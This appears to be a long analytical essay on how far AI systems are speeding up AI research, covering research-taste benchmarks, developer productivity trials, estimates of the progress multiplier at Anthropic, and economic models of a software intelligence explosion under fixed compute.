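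The agents worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of compute, or a little over $22 an hour. Two people working normal hours for a week would put in about 80 hours, so the agents spent roughly ten times as long on the problem. The comparison is therefore a poor measure of who has better ideas per hour, although a company mostly cares about the result and its price. More importantly, the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. Methods in AI research often work at small scale and fail at large scale, and a large part of a researcher's skill is judging which small-scale results will hold up. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

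*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests more directly how well AI systems choose experiments. It defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, and its benchmark covers the last two. To avoid measuring coding skill, it splits the work between two AI systems. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. The Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 chip and reports back. The Researcher then designs the next experiment, and the cycle repeats until the Researcher has used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours have passed.

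The eight tasks include choosing training data and fine-tuning existing models. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI and Google DeepMind to do the same tasks with the same Coder and budgets. The experts could not use AI to plan experiments or interpret results. The benchmark sets a demanding standard by comparing each model with the best expert attempt at each task.

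The main measure is the chip time a human expert needs to reach a given score, divided by the chip time the model needs. If the expert needs 20 hours and the model needs 10, the ratio is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a ratio of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, had a ratio of 0.07, meaning that the expert could match o1's final result with about 7% of the chip time o1 used. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert, including the expert's pay.

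The interval is wide because a model's results often vary enormously between tasks. The leading models' efficiency score has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the experts, which don't account for chip time, have doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration.

TasteVal's tasks suit AI in one important way, because the Researcher can see a reliable score after each experiment. Researchers at the frontier often have to invent their own measure of progress and may choose a bad one. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore made versions of four tasks that hid the scoring method. Claude Opus 5.0's score fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The comparison also put the models at a disadvantage, because the experts had worked with the score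 visible. Still, a drop of about half is what one would expect if the models' advantage came partly from having a clear target.

The models' ideas were mostly combinations of known techniques. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI system search the literature and sort 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. Many followed an existing recipe or combined published methods, and a few changed the structure of a method. None contained a structural component new to the literature. A further search through about 1,600 experiments from the best runs found none either.

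The human experts' submissions contained no inventions either. Of those submissions, 20% followed existing recipes, 72% combined published methods and 8% modified one. A single chip and 40 hours may be too little for anyone to invent something worth submitting. The test gives no reason to think that AI can produce a fundamentally new idea, but it also does not show that people would have produced one in the same conditions.

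### Analyse

The experts were visibly better at judging whether a result meant anything. Training involves some randomness, so two runs with the same settings can end with different scores. If identical runs typically differ by two points, a one-point improvement may be luck, and building on it may waste the next experiment. In the records that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts measured this variation in their first experiment and later threw out any single-run improvement smaller than it. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. It also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, so it seldom abandoned an idea partway through.

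Models are getting better at predicting how an experiment will turn out, which can make running it unnecessary. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models 1,173 experiments from the earlier runs and asked them to predict each score. The models performed about halfway between a crude forecaster, which guesses that each score will equal the previous one, and a perfect forecaster, which would still make some errors because of the randomness in training.

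Anthropic studied how well models choose what to try next after an analysis. It used real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as a model's unexpectedly poor score on a benchmark. In each session, it found a moment when the researcher had taken a detour, showed a model the work up to that point, and asked the model for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better step.

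Anthropic picked 129 moments at which the researcher was known to have gone wrong, and a judge compared the researcher's next move with a model's suggestion. The judge preferred the suggestions of Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, 51% of the time, and those of Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time. On another 127 moments, where the researcher's next move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

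Neither figure measures how often the model would beat the researcher on ordinary decisions, which could be of either kind. If every decision belonged to one of these two groups, a model with these success rates would beat the researcher more than half the time only when over two-thirds of the researcher's decisions were weak. That seems unlikely for skilled staff. The test is better evidence of improvement from one model to the next. It also suggests a practical use, since a second opinion that is often right when the researcher is wrong can help even if it is usually worse than the researcher's own choice.

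Another problem with the design is that the judge could see where the researcher's choice had led, but nobody had tried the model's suggestion. An untried idea can look better than one that was tried and failed, because its problems have not yet appeared. The second set of moments shows that the judge did not simply favour Claude, but it does not remove this problem.

### Communicate

There is the least evidence about how findings, status and decisions are reported. Agents do write reports for one another. The Claude agents in the safety experiment shared results with agents working in parallel, and TasteVal's Coder wrote up each experiment for the Researcher. OpenAI's quieter support channel suggests people are also asking one another for less help. An Anthropic employee described a request that now goes to Claude as "a lost bid for human collaboration".

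Some of this phase may disappear without anyone automating it. People write memos because their colleagues were not there when the work happened. Epoch AI points out that AI systems might have other ways to communicate and might not need memos. Its list of tasks describes how people do AI research, so counting automated tasks could miss progress made in other ways.

### Decide, and what people still do

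People set the problem in the most impressive results from every company. Anthropic chose the code to speed up and the safety question to investigate, Google's engineers wrote the tests that guided AlphaEvolve, and Jaffe and Sherburn wrote TasteVal's tasks. Once somebody has decided what to pursue and how to recognise success, AI can now do much of the rest, sometimes better than an expert. There is far less evidence that it can make those decisions well, and TasteVal doesn't test the choice of problem.

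OpenAI found that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of the agents' output, but that share would be small even if agents did all the planning. A decision to abandon a project takes one sentence, while the project's code may run to thousands of lines. OpenAI's direct statement that people still set its research priorities is stronger evidence that people direct the research.

OpenAI's staff also decide how its chips are used. In August, after early signs that its Astra model might have critical cyberattack abilities, the company required staff to run it in more secure environments. In the following week, chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed. Researchers shifted about 85% of that capacity to other models. An agent that could improve Astra would still have depended on people for permission and hardware.

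People also do a good deal of work below this level, including steering agents through longer tasks, reviewing code, designing measures of success where no obvious one exists, and judging whether a small result is real and will hold in a larger model. Claude has begun to do some of this work, such as code review. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) is an attempt to track the division of labour. By the company's figures, Claude led 26% of the work and no measured part was fully autonomous, so people were still doing or closely directing most of the work in September.

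Faster agents can make the remaining human work more demanding. Anthropic's employees now produce far more ideas, tools and proposed projects than the company can pursue, and someone has to choose among them. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks.

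## How much faster AI progress has become

Making a researcher ten times faster speeds up AI progress by less than ten times, because people and chips still slow other parts of the work. Output per researcher is how much work one person finishes in a given time. Research speed is how quickly a team gets from an idea to a tested improvement. The pace of AI progress is how quickly the models themselves get better, and the progress multiplier refers only to this pace.

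Suppose a researcher spends five days writing code for an experiment, which then runs for five days. An agent cuts the coding to half a day, making it ten times as fast. The result arrives after five and a half days instead of ten, so research is about 1.8 times as fast. If such research normally accounts for half of the improvement in the next model, and a larger training run accounts for the other half and doesn't speed up, AI progress becomes only about 1.4 times as fast.

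### Amdahl's law and the queue for chips

Amdahl's law makes the first of these steps exact. Let a job take one unit of time without AI. AI speeds up a share *p* of that time by a factor *s*. The untouched share still takes 1 − *p*, and the rest now takes *p*/*s*. Dividing the old time by the new time gives

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If AI makes 60% of the work ten times faster, the whole job takes 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46 of the original time, so it runs about 2.2 times faster. If AI speeds up 90% of the work by the same factor, the job takes 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 of the original time and runs about 5.3 times faster. Infinitely fast agents would raise these speedups only to 2.5 and 10 times. In the 90% case, the 10% of the work that AI does not touch takes up more than half of the new total time.

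Limited compute lowers the figures further. Suppose a ten-week project has six weeks of human work and four weeks of waiting for experiments. Agents do 90% of the human work ten times faster, which shrinks the six weeks to a little over one. The four weeks of waiting remain, so the project runs about twice as fast instead of 5.3 times as fast. If everyone in the company does the same, more experiments share the same chips and the wait gets longer.

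The law also doesn't account for people changing which tasks they do. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that an Anthropic researcher told METR that colleagues used to pass over ideas that needed a day or two of coding, but now test far more of them with AI help. People may also get more out of each hour of chip time by choosing experiments more carefully.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, uses a model that allows for this. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from a doubled pace of AI progress and works backwards to the increase in research labour that it would need:

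1. A model's capability depends on the compute used to train it and on how efficiently the training methods use that compute. If the two normally contribute equally and compute keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency has to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra puts the requirement at about 2.5 to 3 times, then widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.
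2. Finding more efficient methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that they matter about equally, in a standard economic formula called a Cobb-Douglas function. Research speed then grows with the square root of labour, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times needs 4 to 9 times as much labour.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. To hold the new pace after several months of it, the labour increase might now have to be about tenfold.

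Cotra means ten days of work in each calendar day. This is worth more than having ten times the staff, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

The answer is sensitive to the second step. If labour had only half the weight of compute, research speed would grow with the cube root of labour, and a speed-up of 2.5 times would need about sixteen times as much labour. The formula also assumes that extra labour can always partly make up for scarce chips. TasteVal makes this more plausible, since the best model it tested reached the experts' scores with less than half their chip time, but its tasks were small and came with a clear score.

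### Trials and polls of productivity

METR has tested output per person in randomised trials, though with open-source software developers, not AI researchers. The developers listed the tasks they planned to do, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one, and the developers recorded how long it took. In the first trial, from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Bowley (2026) points out in *METR's developer productivity research* that the developers believed AI had sped them up.

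METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and published the results in a February 2026 update (METR, 2026). For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, which would make them about 1.2 times as fast. For the 47 newcomers, tasks took 4% less time. Both confidence intervals included a slowdown of up to 9%, so neither result establishes a gain.

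By then many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they were withholding tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said they held back tasks that would take two hours with AI instead of twenty, which kept tenfold gains out of the data. Another participant completed none of the tasks on which METR forbade AI. Timing had also become unreliable because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran.

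METR therefore thinks the true gain was probably larger than the measured one, and is changing the trial design. Its options include running shorter trials with better pay and assigning every participant the same tasks. The two trials are decent evidence that AI tools went from hindering experienced developers to helping them during 2025, but poor evidence of how much. They also predate the models that Anthropic and OpenAI use now.

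Surveys give larger figures. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median participant reported working 3 times as fast with AI, while the median increase in the value of the work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. Participants put the increase in value at 1.3 times for March 2025, when developers in METR's first trial were working more slowly with AI. The survey and the trial involved different people, but the contrast is a reason to treat the survey figures with caution. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly the developers in the trial had misjudged theirs.

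In a March 2026 poll, 130 employees from Anthropic's research teams were asked to compare their output with Mythos Preview to what it would have been without any AI. The median answer was 4 times as much. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, not extra tasks they took on only because AI had made them easy. Anthropic still expects the true figure was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about possible biases or exactly what the question meant. METR had criticised an earlier staff survey at Anthropic for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

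Taken at face value, the poll implies that progress became 1.5 times as fast, not four times, under the simple version of Cotra's model with equal weights at both steps. In that version, quadrupling labour only doubles research speed, and doubling research speed makes progress 1.5 times as fast. If the staff overestimated their gain by a factor of two, progress would be only 1.2 times as fast. By October, staff voting with emoji in informal polls put their speed-up from the best internal model at about 12 times. The same calculation then makes progress 2.2 times as fast, but METR treated those votes as very loose evidence.

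Published code can be used to estimate how much engineers produce without relying on anyone's memory. Epoch AI examined changes to OpenAI's public Codex repository and asked three frontier models how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each one without AI. On a small but growing share of working days, the models' estimates for a single contributor's changes totaled more than 24 hours, which is more than anyone could do unaided in a day. The method depends on the accuracy of those estimates, and the time needed to reproduce a change does not measure its value.

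Writing more code does not necessarily lead to more experiments. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a page on the forum LessWrong, cites data that OpenAI released in November. Its researchers' use of coding agents had grown by about 900% since July, and code per contributor had risen steeply, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. Grendel1209 argues that this makes a doubling of progress at Anthropic less likely, since OpenAI has similar models and should see similar gains. The number of experiments would be expected to level off if chips had become the limit. But the experiments may also have become larger or better chosen, so the data are stronger evidence against inferring progress from code than against faster progress itself.

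### How fast the models are improving

The pace of progress has to be measured from the models' results. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon, a combined index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working machine-learning code without outside tools. For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to the early data and checked how well each predicted the next six months. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date.

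Progress had sped up since 2023 on three of the four measures. Two straight lines fit the data best overall, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started with a one-time jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. But several steepening curves fit individual measures nearly as well, so the data could not show whether progress had moved to a faster constant rate or was still accelerating. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

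Epoch AI dates the change in its Capabilities Index to April 2024, after which the best score rose 90% faster than before.

The time horizon shows a similar change. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure at METR. It is the length of task, as timed with human experts, that a model completes half the time. The horizon used to double about every seven months, or grow 3.3-fold in a year. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth in a year. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks.

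Horizons this long are hard to measure. The version of the test that METR (2026) released in January had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the other lengths. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on that test, but Cotra (2026) noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The November tasks extend the range, but the slope still depends somewhat on which tasks METR includes.

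Most of this acceleration came too early for coding agents to have caused it. It began in 2024, when Claude wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's merged code. Since then the doubling time has fallen only from roughly four months to 3.6. If AI help had doubled the whole field's pace during the past year, the doubling time for recent models should be closer to two months, although a trend line that also covers earlier models would hide part of the change.

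### A second acceleration at Anthropic

The evidence that AI is now speeding up AI progress comes mainly from a later change at one company, Anthropic. METR's staff spent eleven weeks assessing the company, interviewing researchers and examining results for unreleased models. They compared progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025, using Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index.

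Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa explains that different assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well. Most of METR's team concluded from these scores and the redacted evidence that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. A figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

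METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration still present in October 2026. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. The evidence METR used to separate the causes is not public, so the other explanations need to be tested against public evidence.

The simplest explanation is more compute. Training compute has grown for years, but steady growth produces steady progress, so only faster growth could explain an acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that supports this. He wrote that most of the Claude models released this year, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic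 operations to train, often far fewer. A sudden increase in the size of training runs is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. The supply of chips for experiments may still have grown faster, which would speed up research even if people did all of it. Hiring would too, and one Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Reinforcement learning is a stronger rival explanation for the acceleration. In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong page, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist separates the Epoch index by company. OpenAI accounted for almost all of the 2024 acceleration. Anthropic's models showed no sign of it, but they sped up in late 2025. Each company's rate of improvement roughly doubled once, then stayed roughly constant. Hardly anyone credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because agents were too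 weak at the time. Anthropic's acceleration might therefore be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, a year later.

METR's estimate of the acceleration since October 2025 fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. It suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than others are. The lower estimate would also make sense if OpenAI had already sped up during the baseline period, because the field as a whole would then show a smaller change afterwards.

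If reinforcement learning caused the break, Anthropic's progress should now continue at the new rate, or slow down as the easy gains run out. If AI help caused it, progress should speed up further as the models improve. *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (2026) notes that an internal Anthropic model scored 186.3 on the company's index, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best public model. Another commenter calculated that this was in line with the recent trend. The faster rate has therefore lasted into November, but one model that fits the trend is not evidence of further acceleration and doesn't settle which explanation is right.

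*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before any reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning accounted for all the recent gains, this loss would have kept falling at its old rate. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in December, and 机器之心 describes a large drop for the internal model of November. This suggests that the gains do not all come from reinforcement learning. However, one model is not enough to establish a trend, and a larger model or better data would also lower the loss, whether people or AI did the research.

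The choice of benchmark also affects how large the acceleration looks. The measures that sped up in Epoch AI's study mainly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. METR's November update also included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one of these tasks, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff found none of them useful. The pace of progress could therefore have doubled on checkable tasks while models improved much less at choosing research directions.

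*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that one more degree Celsius is the same amount of heating anywhere on a thermometer, but nobody has shown that one more point on an AI index is always the same amount of improvement. Some apparent acceleration could therefore come from how the scale spaces its points. This objection weakens every estimate of the multiplier, high or low, but it has less force where several measures built in different ways change together, as they did in 2024.

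The estimated acceleration also depends on the line fitted to the points. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone can be read as showing a single jump at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace. The unreleased models make that reading hard to defend. But dprkay (2026) shows in *dprkay's Shortform* that a jump at Mythos followed by a rate 1.63 times the earlier one also fits well, which would mean a lasting acceleration, though a smaller one than METR's main figure.

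Reinforcement learning is thus the best explanation of the break in 2024 and probably contributed to Anthropic's break in late 2025. AI help probably accounts for part of the pace since then, given that agents now do so much of the research, but the public data alone would not support attributing as much as 80% of the pace to it.

### Estimates of the present multiplier

Lifland, Halstead and Kokotajlo belong to the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) combine METR's doubling with its guess of 80% and estimate that AI is progressing at 1.7 times its historical rate. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a figure that high by November. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had also expected a much lower figure.

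| Source of the estimate | Date | Pace compared with the historical rate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, as Mowshowitz reports | Forecast for 2026 | 1.15 to 1.3 times | Speed-up expected this year |
| Anthropic's public risk report, as Brinsa reports | August 2026 | Less than 2 times | Speed-up of research from AI |
| Anthropic's private version of that report, as Brinsa reports | August 2026 | Just below 2 times | Central estimate, which the company thought more likely too high than too low |
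| Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, as Mowshowitz reports | September 2026 | At least 1.5 times | Speed-up at Anthropic |
| METR | November 2026 | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising | All causes, on well-specified tasks at Anthropic |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | 1.7 times | The part due to AI, derived from METR's figures |

These estimates are not independent, because Lifland and colleagues rely on METR, which relied on Anthropic's data. The multiplier of 1.7 from Lifland and colleagues also looks more precise than it is. If 80% of the increase is due to AI, METR's range implies a multiplier between about 1.2 and 2.6, and this doesn't include uncertainty about the 80%. If reinforcement learning explains more of the change than METR believes, the multiplier is towards the bottom of that range.

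Comparing progress with its historical rate could also understate the progress multiplier, which compares today's pace with the pace people would manage today without AI. If the past year of fast research has used up many of the easy ideas, people without AI would now progress more slowly than they did in 2024, and the 2024 pace would be too fast a baseline. The push test, in which a company withdraws its newest models from some of its researchers, would measure AI's contribution directly, but no company has published one.

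## When improvement sustains itself

A progress multiplier of 1.7 or 2 measures how fast AI is improving now, but not whether the pace will keep rising. Suppose a company gets a coding agent that doubles the speed of its research and never improves. Each advance takes half as long, but is still harder to find than the last, so progress still slows, only from a higher speed. Now suppose each advance also makes the agent better at finding the next one. If this effect outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas, progress accelerates even if the company never adds another person or chip.

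Yudkowsky's 2013 paper made an intelligence explosion depend on returns of this kind. Two numbers are enough to state the condition.

### The simplest model

Let *S* be the quality of AI software, which here means everything except hardware, including algorithms, training methods and data. Let *R* be cumulative research input, the total of all research effort so far. The model assumes that

*S* = *R*ʳ

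Each time cumulative research doubles, software quality doubles *r* times. At *r* = 2, software becomes four times as good, and at *r* = 0.5, about 1.4 times as good. A low *r* means good ideas run out quickly.

The model also assumes that the research effort a company can make per month depends on its software:

effort = *S*ᶠ

With people and chips fixed, a 1% improvement in software raises research effort by about *f*%. If people do all the research, *f* is 0. If AI does all of it, and doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, *f* is 1. Between these extremes, *f* measures how fully AI replaces human work. It is not the share of code that AI writes, because AI could write all the code while better AI added little to total research effort.

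Together, the two imply that *R* grows at a rate of *R*ʳᶠ. If *r* × *f* equals 1, research input grows exponentially. If it is below 1, effort rises too slowly to keep up with the growing difficulty, and each doubling of software takes longer than the one before. If it is above 1, each doubling takes less time. In every case, a doubling takes 2 to the power (1/*r* − *f*) times as long as the previous one.

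The numbers in this table are illustrations, not estimates. Staff and chips stay fixed throughout.

| Case | *r* | *f* | *r* × *f* | Months for each successive doubling of software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do all the research | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 6, 10.7, 19.0, 33.9 |
| An agent that never improves doubles their speed | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 3, 5.3, 9.5, 17.0 |
| AI replaces human work in part | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 6, 7.6, 9.5, 12.0 |
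| AI replaces nearly all human work | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.08 | 6, 5.7, 5.5, 5.2 |

Real progress has not slowed the way it does in the top row, because companies have kept hiring people and buying chips. The bottom row barely passes the threshold, and its pace would take fifteen doublings, or about five and a half years, to double. So a loop can sustain itself without producing the explosion within weeks that some forecasters expected, or giving a leader much advantage in the loop's early years.

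In practice *f* would rise as AI learned to do more of the work, and by Amdahl's law it would fall if the remaining human tasks became the bottleneck.

### Estimates of *r*

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, considers what would happen once AI could do all AI research. In that case *f* is 1 and the outcome depends only on *r*. Eth and Davidson call self-sustaining acceleration on fixed hardware a "software intelligence explosion" and the alternative a "fizzle".

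Software could improve quickly even if progress were slowing. If software took a month to double when full automation arrived, and *r* were 0.7, the following doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software would still improve about thirtyfold in under a year. If *r* were 3, the following doublings would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, therefore treat the initial speed-up from automation and *r* as separate quantities.

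Researchers can estimate *r* before full automation by dividing the growth rate of software quality by the growth rate of research input. For example, in their Forethought report, Eth and Davidson take a finding that the typical family of computer algorithms became 28% more efficient each year, and divide that rate by the roughly 7% annual growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. This gives an *r* of 4, which they treat with great caution.

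Estimates for AI are mostly lower. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) provide two later sets of estimates. The ranges in the table are a mix of 90% and 95% intervals.

| Field | Central estimate of *r* | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 | Epoch AI, as Forethought reports |
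| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | Ho and Whitfill, as Tadepalli reports |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | Davidson and Houlden, as Tadepalli reports |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | Erdil and colleagues, as Tadepalli reports |
| Language models, mainly the efficiency of training | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Ho and Whitfill, as Tadepalli reports |
| Language models, mainly the efficiency of running them | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | Tadepalli |

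Only one of these ranges lies wholly above 1. Eth and Davidson's best guess was higher, at 1 to 4, because efficiency figures miss some kinds of progress. Better prompting or tools can improve a model, and a model can learn to do things that no earlier model could do, however much was spent. They thought each might raise *r* by up to a factor of two. These adjustments are judgements, and they are large enough to decide whether *r* is above or below 1.

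Ho and Whitfill object to the data behind all such estimates, including their own. One of their measures of research input counts published papers in a field, but ideas cross between fields. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses a type of connection that came largely from computer vision. Their other measure counts staff and compute at OpenAI, which leaves out the academic research OpenAI draws on. That research has probably grown more slowly than the companies have, so including it would raise *r*. For software quality, they have only an average growth rate, which hides any change in that rate.

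Their objection to the model itself is harder to answer. Economists designed it for whole economies, where the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year. In a software intelligence explosion, the number of AI researchers would grow by orders of magnitude. The model would then predict almost instant progress, even though experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. It also ignores differences in researchers' ability. A million copies of a weak AI may contribute less than one good researcher, and nobody has measured how the two compare.

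Whatever *r* is now, it must eventually fall, because fixed hardware limits how capable AI can become. Eth and Davidson doubt that this limit lies just above the level of the first AI able to do all AI research, partly because training such an AI will probably take far more computation than a human brain uses while growing up.

### Whether research would run out of chips

All these estimates come from periods when computing power was growing quickly. More chips allow more and larger experiments, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from hardware. If so, progress on fixed hardware would be slower than the historical *r* implies.

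Forethought replies that better software also reduces the compute that experiments need. Small experiments can also substitute for large ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. AI researchers could also catch more bugs before an experiment began, stop it as soon as the result was clear, and work more on methods that need few chips, such as prompting. Eth and Davidson still halved their best guess for *r*, to between 0.5 and 2, to allow for fixed hardware.

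In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well research labour can replace compute. They used the elasticity of substitution, which is how much a company changes its mix of two inputs when their relative price changes. If the elasticity is above 1, enough extra labour can make up for scarce chips. If it is below 1, a fixed supply of chips caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to become so much easier to find that a fixed human staff could also cause one, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

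Whitfill and Wu's data contain 27 observations covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. Measured with raw compute, the elasticity of substitution is 2.58, which means labour and compute replace each other easily. But frontier models also grew, and the price of one experiment near frontier size rose faster than wages. When Whitfill and Wu counted these experiments instead of raw compute, the elasticity was about zero, which means extra labour cannot replace them.

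The result near zero rests on especially weak data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of possible frontier experiments constant by assumption, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. The ratio is in doubt even for 2024, since Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an Epoch AI estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

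Whether Forethought's reply succeeds depends on how large experiments have to be. If researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed size, it succeeds, because better software keeps reducing the compute those experiments require. If they need models near the frontier, the reply fails, because the same improvement that reduces the compute for an old experiment also moves the frontier up. Whitfill and Wu add that extrapolating from small models does not remove the bottleneck unless AI keeps getting better at extrapolating.

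The evidence is mixed on how far AI research can advance without more chips. OpenAI's predictions for GPT-4 suggest that small experiments can be informative, and TasteVal found AI rapidly improving at getting results from limited chip time. But the method that Claude agents found in Anthropic's safety experiment did not transfer cleanly to production-size models. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a finding that training efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Some algorithms may therefore be of little use until a company has more chips to train with. Alternatively, researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because companies building ever larger ones wanted such algorithms.

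Ho and Whitfill consider an intermediate case in which extra labour always helps, but compute has about two-thirds of the weight in research, based on its share of research spending. Doubling AI labour then raises research effort by only about 26%. In the simple model, *f* can be no higher than one-third even when AI replaces every researcher, so *r* must exceed 3 for acceleration. All their central estimates of *r* are below 3. For language models, the estimate is 1.89, which gives 0.63 when multiplied by one-third, below the threshold of 1. With the equal weights that Cotra assumed, the result would be about 0.95, just short of the threshold.

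This makes the weight of compute at least as important as the exact value of *r*. Most central estimates of *r* for AI lie between about 0.8 and 1.9, while the compute adjustment alone can divide the product by two or three. Because of this adjustment, full automation of human research would not guarantee a self-sustaining loop.

Training time could also slow progress, since a large model can take months to train. Eth and Davidson argue that companies could use part of each efficiency gain to train models faster. For example, after a thirtyfold gain, a company could train a model with ten times as much effective compute in a third of the time. They expect training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

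### When AI does only part of the research

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect AI to create most of its economic value outside research. They also think research is harder to automate than it looks, because most of a researcher's tasks require abilities besides reasoning, such as acting independently and keeping track of a long project. If they are right, *f* could stay low well after AI becomes excellent at mathematics and code.

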